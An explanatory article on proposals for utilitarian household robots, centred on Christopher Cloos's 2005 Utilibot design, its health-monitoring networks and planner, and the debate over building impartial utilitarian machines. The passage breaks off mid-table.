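# Utilitarian robots: the Utilibot and other proposals for machines that maximize human well-being

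## Utilitarianism and the idea of building it into a robot

A utilitarian robot chooses what to do by working out which possible action would do the most good for the people affected. In *The Utilibot Project*, Christopher Cloos (2005) proposed one for the home that would mop the floor, make tea and monitor its owner's health, making its choices according to what is best for human well-being. The paper sketches a design but does not report a working robot. Around the same time, philosophers and computer scientists were debating whether anyone should want such a robot. Both the design and the debate rely on utilitarianism, a moral theory that was then a little over two centuries old.

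### Act utilitarianism

According to act utilitarianism, an act is right if no available alternative would produce more total well-being. Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick, the theory's classic defenders, held that well-being consists of pleasure and the absence of pain. Their version is called hedonistic act utilitarianism. Rosenqvist (2020), in *Hedonistic Act Utilitarianism*, defines it as the view that the right acts are those that produce at least as large a surplus of pleasure over pain as the agent's other options would, and that they are right for that reason.

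People often shorten this to "the greatest happiness for the greatest number", which is misleading. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* that an act can make most people happier and still be wrong if the few lose much more than the many gain, because only the total matters. He also splits the classic theory into eleven claims, most of which a person could accept without the others. Someone might agree that only consequences make acts right or wrong (consequentialism) but give extra weight to the worst off, or deny that pleasure is the only good. An engineer who sets out to "implement utilitarianism" takes a position on all of these claims, knowingly or not.

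One of the eleven is impartiality, which means giving an equal gain or loss the same weight whoever receives it. Mill wrote in *Utilitarianism* (1861) that a person choosing between their own happiness and other people's must be "as impartial as a disinterested and benevolent spectator". A household robot would therefore give its owner's headache no more weight than a visitor's equally bad one. Mill's demand also covers the chooser's own happiness, and how that applies to a robot is a separate dispute.

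Utilitarians add up well-being, or how well a life is going for the one living it, but they disagree about what it consists of. Hedonism is only one account. LibreTexts' *Utilitarianism*, a textbook, contrasts it with theories on which a life goes well when the person's desires are satisfied, and with theories that give an objective list of goods such as friendship and health. A household robot's behavior would depend on which theory it followed. Suppose a man with a weak heart asks his robot for a third whisky. A robot that maximizes satisfied desires would pour it, while one that maximizes health would refuse. A robot that maximizes pleasure would have to weigh this evening's enjoyment against the bad nights that may follow.

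The desire account needs some repair before anyone could use it, because people sometimes want things by mistake. In Sinnott-Armstrong's example, a person wants to drink a glass of acid, thinking it is beer. Some utilitarians therefore count only the desires a person would have if well informed, but a robot would then have to guess at desires nobody has expressed. Cloos started from health, which a machine can at least partly measure from a person's vital signs.

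### Expected utility

Nobody knows for certain what an act will lead to, so utilitarians usually borrow a method from decision theory, the study of rational choice under uncertainty. They multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, then add up the results. The sum is the act's expected utility.

EU(a) = P(o₁ | a) × U(o₁) + P(o₂ | a) × U(o₂) + …

Here P(o₁ | a) is the probability of outcome o₁ if the agent does act a, and U(o₁) is the value of that outcome. For an impartial utilitarian, U is the sum of everyone's well-being, weighted equally. The agent picks the act with the highest expected utility.

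For example, a robot might work in a flat that Ruth and Sam share. The carpet is dusty and Sam has asthma, but Ruth has just fallen asleep after a bad night. The robot can vacuum now or wait until the evening. The numbers below are invented.

| Action | What might happen | Probability | Ruth | Sam | Total | Probability × total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuum now | Ruth wakes | 0.7 | −10 | +6 | −4 | −2.8 |
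| Vacuum now | Ruth sleeps on | 0.3 | 0 | +6 | +6 | +1.8 |
| Wait | Sam has an asthma attack | 0.2 | 0 | −20 | −20 | −4.0 |
| Wait | Nothing happens | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Vacuuming now has an expected utility of −2.8 + 1.8 = −1, while waiting has −4. So the robot vacuums, and probably wakes Ruth. Waiting would most likely have hurt nobody, but a one-in-five chance of an asthma attack outweighs a likely but smaller loss. If the chance of an attack were below one in twenty, the robot would wait. If Ruth had the asthma and Sam were asleep, with the same numbers, the robot would still vacuum, because the sum doesn't depend on who bears which loss.

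The table makes the large assumption that Ruth's lost sleep and Sam's attack can be measured on a single scale. We can learn which of two things Ruth prefers by asking what she would choose, but her choices don't show whether her preference is stronger than Sam's. Utilitarians have proposed many ways to solve this problem of interpersonal comparison, and Sinnott-Armstrong reports in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that each has been criticized.

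### A standard for acts and a method for choosing them

Suppose the robot vacuums and wakes Ruth, and Sam would have been fine anyway. Did the robot act wrongly? Philosophers discuss a similar case in which a person, Alice, buys a runaway teenager a bus ticket home, and the teenager dies when the bus crashes in a freak accident. Some utilitarians say Alice acted wrongly, because the actual consequences were terrible, but deserves no blame. Others say rightness depends on the consequences she foresaw, or could reasonably have foreseen, so she did nothing wrong.

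A moral theory might offer a criterion of rightness, which states what makes an act right, and a decision procedure, which is the method an agent uses to choose. The two can differ, just as an investor can judge a stock by its total return and still do best by buying an index fund and never trying to forecast returns. Most utilitarians have offered their principle as a criterion of rightness. Bentham, whose name people associate with moral arithmetic, wrote that nobody should expect to go strictly through his calculation before every moral judgment.

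Cloos used the distinction to answer two published objections. The first was that act utilitarianism asks for the act with the best actual consequences, which only an omniscient being could identify. The second, which Cloos took from a 2000 paper by Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser, was that no machine could calculate every consequence of every action for everyone, for all time, and still decide in time to act. Cloos replied that both objections mistake the criterion of rightness for a decision procedure, and that the robot can choose by expected utility while total well-being remains the criterion.

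This removes the need for omniscience. It does less to reduce the computation, because maximizing expected utility still requires calculating over actions, outcomes and people, and a robot that uses it as a procedure has to finish some version of that calculation in time to act. The distinction also helps Cloos's opponents. If total well-being is the standard, then calculating utilities is wrong wherever it leads to worse results than some simpler method. Utilitarians regularly say this about human beings, who are too prone to serious miscalculation. An engineer could therefore accept act utilitarianism in full and still conclude that the best household robot follows a short list of fixed rules. Whether the robot should calculate depends on how well it can do so, which is a question about sensors and software as much as about ethics.

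### Gips's four requirements

James Gips, a computer scientist at Boston College, had divided the job into parts more than a decade earlier. In *Towards the Ethical Robot*, the expanded version of a paper for a 1991 workshop, Gips listed what a robot would need in order to reason as a consequentialist:

1. a way to describe the situation it is in;
2. a way to generate actions it could take;
3. a means of predicting the situation that would follow from each action;
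4. a method for evaluating how good or desirable a situation is.

The robot then takes the action that leads to the best situation. In the flat, it has to detect that Ruth is asleep and that Sam has asthma, predict how noise and dust will affect them, and score the results. It also has to identify the possible actions. The table above lists outcomes for vacuuming and for waiting, but not for shutting Ruth's bedroom door before vacuuming, which might well be better than either. A robot that never considered the best action would choose badly even if its arithmetic were flawless.

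Gips placed the ethics of the system in the evaluation step, but he granted that a program to predict the effects of actions would be extremely difficult to write. His general formula multiplies each person's well-being by a weight and adds the results; a utilitarian gives everyone the same weight. Gips wrote that consequentialist theories face "a tremendous problem of measurement", even though they might look the most "scientific" and the easiest to program. It is unclear, he argued, how anyone could predict people's happiness in a form that can be added up or even compared.

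Gips saw more hope in deontological theories, which hold that some acts are wrong whatever their results. His example was a set of ten rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert, including "Don't kill", "Don't deceive" and "Keep your promise". But a robot may make a promise and then find that keeping it would cause someone pain. Gert's test for justified exceptions is whether an impartial rational person could publicly support them, which Gips thought would be tough to implement.

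### Asimov's laws

Any proposal for robot ethics had to contend with the Three Laws of Robotics, which Isaac Asimov introduced in a 1942 short story. The first is that a robot may not injure a human being or, by failing to act, let one come to harm. The second is that it must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law. The third is that it must protect its own existence unless this conflicts with the first two.

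Gips called Asimov's laws "laws for slaves" and wanted robots that behave more like equals. Cloos viewed Asimov's laws more favorably and cited the first as a statement of the need the Utilibot was meant to serve, but saw a problem with its wording. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had conceded that nobody could build a robot perceptive enough to apply ideas like "injury" and "harm" to real situations, and Cloos concluded that designers had to turn such ideas into quantities.

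The philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson objects to the ranking of Asimov's laws. In the interview *Towards Moral Machines* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), she argues that no duty should always rank first, because any duty can give way to a stronger one in a particular situation. Her collaborator Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, adds that Asimov wrote the laws to generate stories and seemed to spend more time on their weaknesses than on their strengths.

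In the flat with the dusty carpet, the robot harms Ruth by vacuuming if a ruined rest counts as harm, but by waiting it may let Sam come to harm. The first law provides no way to compare the two harms. An expected utility calculation does, but its answer is only as good as the numbers used.

### A field forms, 2004 and 2005

The Andersons conceived of machine ethics at the turn of the century. Michael Anderson recalls in the interview that most people then thought it belonged to science fiction. Machine ethics is the study of how machines ought to behave toward people and other machines, whereas the older field of computer ethics had mostly dealt with how people ought to use computers. In 2004 the Andersons and Chris Armen argued for the new field in a paper for a workshop of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). According to the Andersons' project site, Machine Ethics,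 their first program dates from the same workshop.

The user of that program, Jeremy, lists the possible actions and the people each would affect, then estimates how pleasant the result would be for each person (from 2 down to −2) and how likely it is (0.8, 0.5 or 0.2). Jeremy only does the arithmetic. It multiplies the two numbers for each person, adds up the products for each action and presents the action with the highest total.

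In *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) concluded that a machine could follow hedonistic act utilitarianism at least as well as a person could, given the same data. But they wrote that most ethicists believe the theory permits violating individual rights whenever doing so would increase total pleasure, and their next system balanced several duties instead.

AAAI held a symposium on machine ethics in the autumn of 2005, and its proceedings include Cloos's design for the Utilibot. The table of contents lists nineteen contributions besides the preface (AAAI, 2005), among them a paper on Asimov's laws, another on "Deontological Machine Ethics", and the philosopher Christopher Grau's "There is no I in Robot", on whether robots should be utilitarians. In *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) surveyed the field and found 49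 papers describing 48 ethical machines. Some of these machines existed only on paper, but the survey included them if the description was detailed enough for someone to build from.

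## How the Utilibot was meant to choose its actions

Cloos designed the Utilibot because robots were moving into people's homes, and homes are dangerous. Companies had sold 1.2 million domestic service robots by 2003, and a United Nations report projected 6.6 million by 2007. Accidents at home caused about 12 million nonfatal injuries a year. The deadliest home accidents were falls, poisoning, and fires and burns. A robot that mops floors, boils water and sprays cleaning products could contribute to any of them.

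A home is also hard for a robot to predict. The robot's sensors miss things, people come and go, and a choice it makes now can rule out better ones later. Robots that learn add to the uncertainty because their behavior depends partly on their surroundings. So Cloos asked how a robot could choose actions that don't endanger the people it lives with.

### The Care-O-bot and "safety through morality"

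Engineers at Fraunhofer IPA, a research institute in Stuttgart, had already addressed safety in their Care-O-bot, a mobile robot built to help elderly and disabled people at home. By Cloos's account, they duplicated its critical sensors, assessed what would happen if the system failed, and restricted its motion during certain actions. Cloos considered this "hard coding" safety and doubted it would work in the long term, as robots became more autonomous. He thought a better robot would decide for itself which action would best protect people, whatever it was doing and whoever was nearby.

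Unlike the Utilibot, the Care-O-bot was built. *Care-O-bot II* (Graf, Hans and Schraft, 2004) reports that elderly people from an assisted living facility and a nursing home tested the second model as a walking aid, and that it fetched and carried things in a sample home. *Robotic Home Assistant Care-O-bot 3* (Graf, Reiser and colleagues, 2009) describes the third model's tray, which lets the robot and a person pass objects to each other safely. Because the tray is hardware, it works the same way whatever the robot's software calculates.

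Cloos also pointed out that industrial robots had safety standards while personal robots had none. ISO 13482, an international standard for personal care robots, has since filled that gap. Fraunhofer IPA, whose engineers' approach Cloos thought too limited, says in *Safe Human-Robot Interaction* that it played a major role in drafting the standard.

Cloos called his approach "safety through morality" and contrasted it with the laissez-faire attitude that robots pose no threat and any safety problems will resolve themselves. One reason to doubt that attitude was that the roboticists Alexander Stoytchev and Ronald Arkin had already given a robot a form of frustration, which made it stop its task, and a form of anger, which made it warn a person to leave it alone. Cloos worried that if a robot with such motivations also learned by imitation, it might pick up threatening behavior in an abusive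 household.

Cloos used Rodney Brooks's own earlier work to answer his objection that robots can't perceive the world well enough to apply a concept like "harm". In 1986 Brooks had proposed building robots out of many simple controllers, which react to their surroundings and together produce behavior that looks intelligent, with little central reasoning. Cloos argued that a robot might likewise act morally without understanding moral principles. The comparison is limited, because Brooks wanted to do without elaborate central models and the Utilibot depends on them. It has one model of its owner's body, another of the house, and a planner that works through the consequences of each action.

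To give the planner something to maximize, Cloos started from the view that well-being is the degree to which a person is fully functioning. Psychologists call this approach eudaimonic, from the Greek word for flourishing. On this view, health, safety and survival are the foundation of well-being.

### What version 1.0 would do

Cloos planned three versions of the robot and worked out only the first in any detail. Utilibot 1.0 would look after one person in a controlled setting such as MIT's PlaceLab, a research home with sensors throughout. The person would wear a CPOD, a wireless monitor developed by NASA. It reads blood pressure, temperature, breathing, blood oxygen and the electrical activity of the heart (the electrocardiogram, or ECG). The robot would do three chores, each with its own hazard:

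- mop the floor, at a time when the person is unlikely to walk across it before it dries;
- make a cup of tea, then check that the burner is off and no gas is leaking;
- clean the kitchen countertop without spraying any food.

These cover falls, fires and poisoning, the deadliest home accidents. The robot would also watch for heart attacks, strokes and arrhythmias (disorders of the heart's rhythm). People often mistake a heart attack for indigestion, or have a stroke in their sleep, and every minute of delay does damage. If the robot recognized an emergency, it would call the emergency services, give the person a chewable aspirin (risky in some strokes), give oxygen through a mask, and send the person's vital signs to the dispatcher or the hospital.

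This emergency routine looks a lot like hard coding. Cloos lists what the robot will do once it has recognized an emergency, but doesn't show it weighing one treatment against another. The robot does calculate how likely an emergency is, how urgently to act, and how to do the chores without causing one.

The Wellnet, the software that would make these decisions, has four modules. The User Network tracks the person's health, and the Environment Network tracks hazards in the house. The Decision Network combines this information with the robot's possible actions and assigns values to the outcomes. The Wellnet Planner then works out the best course of action. Together they form the robot's slow, deliberative layer, and a separate layer of quick reactions would handle anything that can't wait.

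### The User Network

A sensor can measure blood pressure but can't directly detect a stroke, so the User Network has to infer whether the user is having one. It starts as a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each variable is a node and arrows run from causes to effects, with probabilities attached. An arrow from high blood pressure to stroke, for example, comes with the probability of a stroke given high blood pressure, written P(Stroke | Hypertension). The engineers would take these probabilities from medical experts, case studies and statistics.

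The robot then adjusts the figures to its owner. When it starts up, the owner fills in a detailed medical questionnaire covering personal and family history, physical capacity, past illnesses, current medication, and risks such as smoking and alcohol. The robot also monitors the owner's vital signs for a short time to establish a baseline. It needs this information because risks differ a lot between people. According to figures Cloos cites, chronic high blood pressure makes a stroke four times as likely, and atrial fibrillation, a common heart rhythm disorder, makes it about five times as likely.

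So far the network describes a single moment. To follow a person over time, Cloos extends it to a dynamic Bayesian network, which updates the probabilities of hidden conditions as sensor readings arrive. It needs a starting estimate, a transition model (how likely each state of health is to lead to each other one) and a sensor model (how likely each reading is in each state of health). In symbols, with x for the person's state of health and e for the sensor evidence, the update is:

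P(xₜ | e₁, …, eₜ) ∝ P(eₜ | xₜ) × Σ P(xₜ | xₜ₋₁) × P(xₜ₋₁ | e₁, …, eₜ₋₁)

The sum on the right predicts the person's present state from all the states they might have been in a moment ago. The term in front corrects this prediction by giving more weight to states of health that would make the latest readings likely. The symbol ∝ means that the results still need to be scaled to add up to 1.

Suppose the prediction gives a 1 in 1,000 chance that the owner is having a stroke. (These numbers are invented.) The ECG then changes in a way that occurs in 60% of strokes and 2% of the time otherwise. That makes a stroke 30 times as likely relative to no stroke, but the probability is still only about 3%. The robot asks about numbness, and the owner reports some. If half of stroke patients would report it and only 1% of other people, the probability jumps to about 60%. For an owner with high blood pressure,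 who starts with four times the risk, the same evidence gives about 86%. (The calculation assumes that the ECG and the numbness are independent pieces of evidence.)

This is why Cloos wanted the robot to ask questions and look for signs such as pale skin and heavy sweating, as well as read the monitor. Cloos chose stroke as the main example because people often have small, unnoticed strokes before a major one, and a robot that detected them could get help early.

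The exact update takes too long to calculate when there are many variables, so Cloos proposed particle filtering, which keeps a large collection of guesses about the person's state. The algorithm moves each guess forward in time according to the transition model, gives more weight to guesses that fit the latest readings, and draws a new collection from the weighted ones. If 600 of 1,000 guesses now include a stroke, the estimated probability is 60%. To test the network in a laboratory, engineers could send the robot simulated ECG readings while the owner acted out the symptoms.

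### The Environment Network

The Environment Network uses the same methods to model the house. It includes the probability of an injury given a hazard, such as a fall given a wet floor or poisoning given carbon monoxide in the air. It also uses stored information about medicines, cleaning products, gases, sharp objects and appliances. The robot would identify products with a bar-code scanner or radio tags and check the air with its own monitors.

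It uses all this to build a hazard map of the house, which records where the dangerous products are and how likely each injury is in each place. The chance of a fall in the kitchen might be low in general but much higher when the floor is wet. Cloos suggested testing this by bringing a new product or hazard into the house. The robot would have to recognize it as dangerous, link it to the harm it could do, and update the map.

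### The Decision Network

The Decision Network adds actions to the two health models, which contain none. It merges the models with general information, such as where the robot is, and takes in suitable actions from a separate Task Network. Each action comes with the conditions it requires and its effects. Heating water for tea, for example, requires water and a hot stove and produces hot water.

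The network also needs a value for how good or bad each outcome would be. Cloos proposed a scale from −1000 (death) to +1000 (optimal vital signs). Engineers would score each outcome by how far the vital signs are from their best or most extreme values. If a body temperature of 108°F (about 42°C) is fatal, then 108°F and above scores −1000. 104°F (40°C) is a high fever but not fatal, so it might score −800.

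Cloos thought this scoring avoided arbitrariness because the best values for vital signs, such as a blood pressure of 120/80, are the same for all humans. Biology does determine what blood pressure is healthy, but it doesn't determine that a high fever should score −800 rather than −300. How well vital signs measure a person's well-being is a separate question.

Nobody could list every combination of symptoms and score each one, so Cloos proposed grouping outcomes by their attributes and combining the scores with a formula called a multiattribute utility function. The damage from a second stroke could then add to the negative score from the first.

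The robot can now calculate expected utilities. But, as Cloos noted, the network on its own handles only single decisions, and a robot doing housework makes a series of decisions in which earlier ones affect later ones. For example, if it starts mopping now, it will have to deal with a wet floor in five minutes.

### The planner, and how rewards differ from utilities

The last module, the Wellnet Planner, treats the problem as a Markov decision process, a model of choice over time made up of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. The Decision Network supplies the transition probabilities T(s, a, s′), the chance that action a in state s will lead to state s′. The engineers supply a reward R(s) for each state that matters. The planner outputs a policy, which gives the robot an action for every state it might enter.

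In a footnote, Cloos distinguishes rewards from utilities. The reward of a state is the short-term value of being in it. Its utility is the long-term value of all the states that are likely to follow. If the robot follows a policy that picks action a in state s, the standard relation between the two is:

U(s) = R(s) + Σ T(s, a, s′) × U(s′)

Planners usually also shrink future values slightly, which this version leaves out. Sitting in the dentist's chair has a low reward but may have a high utility because it prevents toothache later.

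Cloos chose an algorithm called policy iteration to find the best policy. It starts with any policy and calculates the utility of each state under it. It then checks whether a different action would do better in each state, and switches wherever one would. It repeats both steps with the new policy until no switch brings an improvement.

Cloos used rewards to control how the robot trades one aim against another. In an emergency, reaching the phone or the patient would have a high positive reward and every other state a high negative one, so that the robot doesn't take a long, cautious route. If each step elsewhere had a reward of -50, a six-step detour would add up to -300, and the robot would take the shortcut unless the shortcut itself posed a serious risk. For the countertop, the engineers would give spraying a negative reward when food is out. During training, the robot would have to link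 that penalty to the later harm of somebody eating the food and falling ill.

It isn't clear how the utilities and rewards fit together. In a standard Markov decision process, engineers set the rewards and the algorithm calculates the utilities. Cloos has engineers set both the Decision Network's utilities, using the vital-signs scale, and the planner's rewards. One natural way to combine them is to use the vital-signs score as the reward for each state the person might reach, and let the algorithm calculate the rest. But then the penalty for spraying food is redundant, because the planner already accounts for the poisoning. If the engineers keep the penalty, the robot counts the same harm twice and becomes more cautious about food than the vital-signs scale would justify.

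A little extra caution around bleach seems harmless, but a robot with hand-set rewards maximizes well-being only as far as the rewards track it. Cloos could reply that well-being remains the criterion of rightness and the rewards are just part of the decision procedure. That's fair, but engineers still have to get a long list of numbers right in advance, which is a kind of hard coding too.

### Mopping now or later

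In Cloos's description of the mopping decision, the robot considers when people usually walk through the kitchen, its observations of its owner, and the owner's calendar. It can also ask whether the owner will enter the kitchen in the next twenty minutes. Cloos does not work through the decision in numbers, so all the numbers in the following example are invented.

Nora is 80 and lives alone with her Utilibot. It is three in the afternoon and the kitchen floor is dirty. The robot can mop now, wait until Nora has gone to bed, or ask her whether she is about to use the kitchen. If she walks on the wet floor, she has a 5% chance of falling, and a fall counts as minus 600 points on average. A clean floor is worth 5 points if the robot mops this afternoon and 3 if it waits. There is a 30% chance that Nora will answer "yes".

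| When the robot mops | Chance Nora walks in | Chance of a fall | Expected loss | Clean floor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now, without asking | 30% | 1.5% | −9 | +5 | −4 |
| Now, after a "no" | 2% | 0.1% | −0.6 | +5 | +4.4 |
| Now, after a "yes" | 95.3% | 4.8% | −28.6 | +5 | −23.6 |
| Tonight | 2% | 0.1% | −0.6 | +3 | +2.4 |

Suppose policy iteration starts with the policy of mopping immediately in every situation, even after a "yes". After a "yes", waiting until tonight is worth +2.4 and mopping is worth −23.6, so the algorithm switches to waiting there. At the start of the afternoon, waiting is also worth +2.4, while mopping without asking is worth −4. Asking first is worth the same under the starting policy, 0.3 × (−23.6) + 0.7 × 4.4 = −4, because the robot would mop whatever the answer. So the algorithm switches to waiting at the start as well.

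In the second round, the policy is now to wait after a "yes". Asking is therefore worth 0.3 × 2.4 + 0.7 × 4.4 = 3.8, which is more than waiting is worth, so the algorithm switches to asking. A third round changes nothing, so the robot's final policy is to ask Nora, mop if she says no, and otherwise leave the floor until tonight.

A network that scored only "mop" and "wait" would have left the floor dirty all afternoon. The planner does better because it calculates the value of asking a question from what the robot will do with the answer. Asking carries no penalty in this example, and the penalty would be almost zero on the vital-signs scale anyway, since a minor interruption hardly affects anyone's blood pressure, even though Nora might be annoyed by the tenth question of the day.

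### Safety as a number in the sum

Cloos wanted people to be able to rely on household robots to act safely, but nothing in the Wellnet forbids dangerous actions. A fall counts as a negative number and a clean floor as a positive one, and the robot adds them up. Cloos acknowledged that when speed and safety conflict, the rewards specified by the engineers determine the trade-off.

Suppose Nora is on the phone, so the robot can't ask. Guests are coming, and the engineers have raised the value of a clean floor this afternoon from 5 points to 12. Mopping now is worth 12 − 9 = +3, more than the +2.4 for waiting. The robot therefore mops, even though the chance that Nora, who is 80, will fall is still 1.5%. At the original 5 points each, 200 clean floors would be worth as much as avoiding one death.

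Engineers can instead keep safety separate from the reward. In a constrained Markov decision process, the robot maximizes its reward while keeping a second quantity, tallied separately, within a limit. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey of safety research on robots that turn images and instructions into movements, describes SafeVLA, a method of this type that trains a robot to do its task as well as possible while satisfying a set of safety constraints. If Nora's robot were allowed at most a 0.5% chance of causing a fall each time it mopped, it couldn't mop now without asking, even if a clean floor were worth 12,000 points. The Care-O-bot's motion restrictions are a cruder constraint with a similar effect.

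Cloos's approach has some merit. Even mopping at night carries some risk, so a robot that refused all risk would never mop, and whoever sets the limit at 0.5% has to decide that 0.4% is acceptable. A limit also gives the robot no reason to reduce a risk that is already below it, while the Utilibot always has a reason to make Nora a little safer. An engineer could limit the worst risks and use a health score for everything else. But the original design has only the score, so its safety depends on whether someone set all the numbers sensibly.

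### One person's health

Version 1.0 monitors one person. Cloos called this a prudent first restriction, since a robot needs a separate profile for everyone it tracks. The restriction also removes a large part of utilitarianism, because the robot never weighs one person's welfare against another's. It adds up only the monitored person's possible gains and losses, weighted by probability.

Utilibot 1.0 never has to compare one person's loss with another's gain, as the robot in Ruth and Sam's flat did. If Nora's neighbor comes in, slips on the wet floor and breaks his wrist, the robot gives his injury no weight, because it has no medical profile for him and no reading of his pulse. The only exceptions are if the injury somehow affects Nora's vital signs or the engineers have added a special reward.

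So impartiality and the summing of welfare across people play no role in Utilibot 1.0. A selfish owner who cared about nobody else's health could use it unmodified. A nurse who rejects utilitarianism might also approve of most of what it does, since looking after a patient's health is part of many moral outlooks. The design takes from utilitarianism the idea that the right action is the one with the best consequences, and that those consequences can be given numerical values. Objections to trading one person's welfare for another's don't apply to it yet, so a successful test of it wouldn't answer them.

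### Versions 2.0 and 3.0

Cloos expected the robot's ethics and its technology to improve together, and sketched two later versions in a few paragraphs.

| Version | Well-being | People | Main addition to the planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Physical health and survival | One | Markov decision process |
| 2.0 | Also psychological well-being, as pleasure and pain | One | Allowance for what the robot can't observe |
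| 3.0 | Something close to happiness | Two | Game theory |

Utilibot 2.0 would follow Bentham in measuring utility by pleasure and pain. Cloos proposed to quantify these using the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's work on experienced utility, meaning how good or bad an experience feels to the person having it. The owner would also fill in a standard 36-question health survey. The robot would advise on health, suggest and monitor exercise, read e-books aloud and act as a "reflective listener" to help the owner put thoughts and feelings into words. Its list of medical problems would grow to include diabetes, Alzheimer's disease, choking and drowning.

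Version 2.0 would also operate outside the sensor-filled laboratory, in ordinary homes. A standard Markov decision process assumes that the robot knows which state it is in, and Cloos relied on the laboratory to make that roughly true. In a home, the robot would need a partially observable Markov decision process, which plans using a probability for each state the robot might be in. If the robot were unsure whether Nora was in bed or in the bathroom, for example, it could check before wetting the floor.

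Cloos presented the move to pleasure and pain as an expansion of the first version's idea of well-being, but it can also reverse the robot's decisions. For example, version 2.0 might pour the man with the weak heart the third whisky that version 1.0 would refuse him.

Utilibot 3.0 would include a second person, because so much of human happiness depends on relationships. It was the only version that would have to deal with two people's interests at once, and Cloos suggested using game theory, which analyzes what people will do when the result for each depends on the choices of the others. Game theory could help the robot predict that if it mops the kitchen, Ruth will go to the living room and disturb Sam. But it doesn't determine how much Ruth's annoyance counts against Sam's. A utilitarian robot needs a common scale to compare them, and Cloos didn't propose one. He noted that most research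 on multiple agents was about teams of robots, and hoped that some of it would apply to people.

### Whether anyone built it

Cloos reported no experiments, simulations or working Wellnet. The paper describes tests that engineers could run, and relies on other people's work for the robot's body, such as the CPOD and iRobot's Scooba floor-mopping machine. It assumes most of the capabilities a household robot needs, including vision and object handling, and cites references for them.

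Tolmeijer and colleagues call the description "a realistic thought experiment" and found no evaluation of the system. By their account, the paper partly specifies the system but gives no implementation details or code. The Utilibot is the only machine in their survey that they classify as using probabilistic reasoning alone. Most of the others use some form of logic or a formula for picking the option with the best score.

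Cloos seems not to have continued the project. The publications that PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, lists for Cloos after 2005 are about knowledge, justified belief, moral responsibility and philosophical method, and none is a sequel to the Utilibot. Cloos later worked as a philosophy lecturer specializing in epistemology and ethics, according to *Christopher Cloos*, a UC Santa Barbara staff page.

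Other researchers have since designed home robots that choose by utility. In a 2017 design by Van Dang and colleagues, which Tolmeijer and colleagues also list without an evaluation, the robot can respond to a family member's request by obeying, refusing or proposing an alternative. It scores each response against each of Asimov's laws and picks the one with the highest total. *A Self-Negotiation Framework for Ethical Decision-Making during Task Interruptions in Service Robots* (2026) also uses a utility function inspired by utilitarianism, but lets users set its priorities by ranking how they want the robot to behave. Nora could tell such a robot that she would rather risk a wet floor than answer another question, whereas Utilibot 1.0 would decide from her vital signs.

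## The case for making robots impartial utilitarians

Utilibot 1.0 would look after one person and give no weight to a neighbor who slips on a wet floor. Other writers have argued for robots that count everyone's well-being equally. Some think machines could be fairer than people, while others think utilitarianism is the correct moral theory for both, or that its rivals are too hard to program. Nobody has built the robots they describe.

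### Machines without favorites

The Andersons, whose program Jeremy performed utilitarian calculations, thought a machine might follow act utilitarianism better than a person does. People tend to estimate where they should calculate, overlook some possible actions, and favor themselves and those close to them. In *Robot Be Good*, published in Scientific American, the Andersons added that people get carried away by their emotions. They thought a properly trained machine could be impartial and could take account of human emotions without having any.

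They drew on the philosopher Eric Dietrich for an explanation of human favoritism. Dietrich argued that humans evolved in competition with one another and may have inherited a tendency to behave unethically because it helped their ancestors survive. Machines have no such ancestry. Laid out in steps, the argument is:

1. A moral decision-maker should be impartial.
2. People often aren't, because they favor themselves and those close to them.
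3. Engineers could build a machine without that tendency.
4. So a machine could make better moral decisions than people do, given the same information.

Step 2 has experimental support. In *Utilitarianism in minimal-group decision making is less common than equality-based morality*, Roets, Bostyn and colleagues (2020) studied choices between "minimal groups", which psychologists create by dividing people on a trivial basis. Utilitarian choices were less common than equality-based ones and were rarely impartial.

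Step 3 is harder to defend. A robot with no interests of its own has no reason to favor itself, but it can still favor some people over others. Cloos wanted to take the Utilibot's medical probabilities from experts, case studies and statistics. If those studies had mostly followed men, the robot might miss the signs of a stroke in Ruth that it would catch in Sam, even though its formula weights them equally. Bias can also be deliberate. Della Foresta (2020), in *Consequentialism and Machine Ethics*, imagines a self-driving car that always protects its own passengers because customers like that, a bias that serves the manufacturer's interests.

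The Andersons wrote only that a machine "could be designed to be impartial", so someone must still design it that way and check the result. Checking is easier with a robot than with a nurse, because engineers can run the same scenario twice with the people swapped and see whether the robot's choice changes.

A robot can be impartial without being utilitarian. The philosopher Derek Leben based an algorithm for self-driving cars on John Rawls's idea that people should choose principles without knowing who they will turn out to be. *Expanding Nallur's Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (Bauer, 2020) describes how the algorithm finds the lowest payoff under each option and picks the option where that payoff is highest. Suppose a care robot can either bring tea to ten residents, worth 3 points to each, or relieve one resident's severe pain, worth 20. A utilitarian robot makes the tea, because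 30 is more than 20. A robot using Leben's method relieves the pain, because the resident in pain would otherwise be the worst off. Both choices are impartial because they don't depend on who that resident is.

*Impartial Beneficence* (Everett, 2023) describes how ordinary people separate wanting to help everyone equally from being willing to harm some people to benefit others. An argument for impartial robots therefore supports only part of utilitarianism.

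The Andersons also hoped dealing with ethical robots might inspire people to behave better. Serafimova (2020), in *How to Assign Weights to Values?*, doubts this would have much effect, arguing that machine learning and an AI moral adviser are not enough to rid people of racist attitudes.

### The same duty for people and machines

Lucas and Comstock (2015), in *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?*, start from what people ought to do. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

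1. People have one overriding duty, which is to "satisfice" expected welfare.
2. Artificial agents have the same duties as people.
3. So artificial agents have that one overriding duty as well.

Lucas and Comstock call the theory satisficing hedonistic act utilitarianism. "Satisficing", a term from economics, normally means choosing a good enough option instead of searching for the best. Lucas and Comstock count an option as good enough if it makes some people happier and nobody less happy. They also take into account the time and effort needed to gather information and do the calculation.

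Suppose a care robot has half an hour to spare for Ada and Tom, with these invented effects on their happiness:

| Action | Ada | Tom | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read to Ada | +3 | 0 | +3 |
| Take Tom for a walk | 0 | +4 | +4 |
| Play dance music in the lounge | +9 | −1 | +8 |

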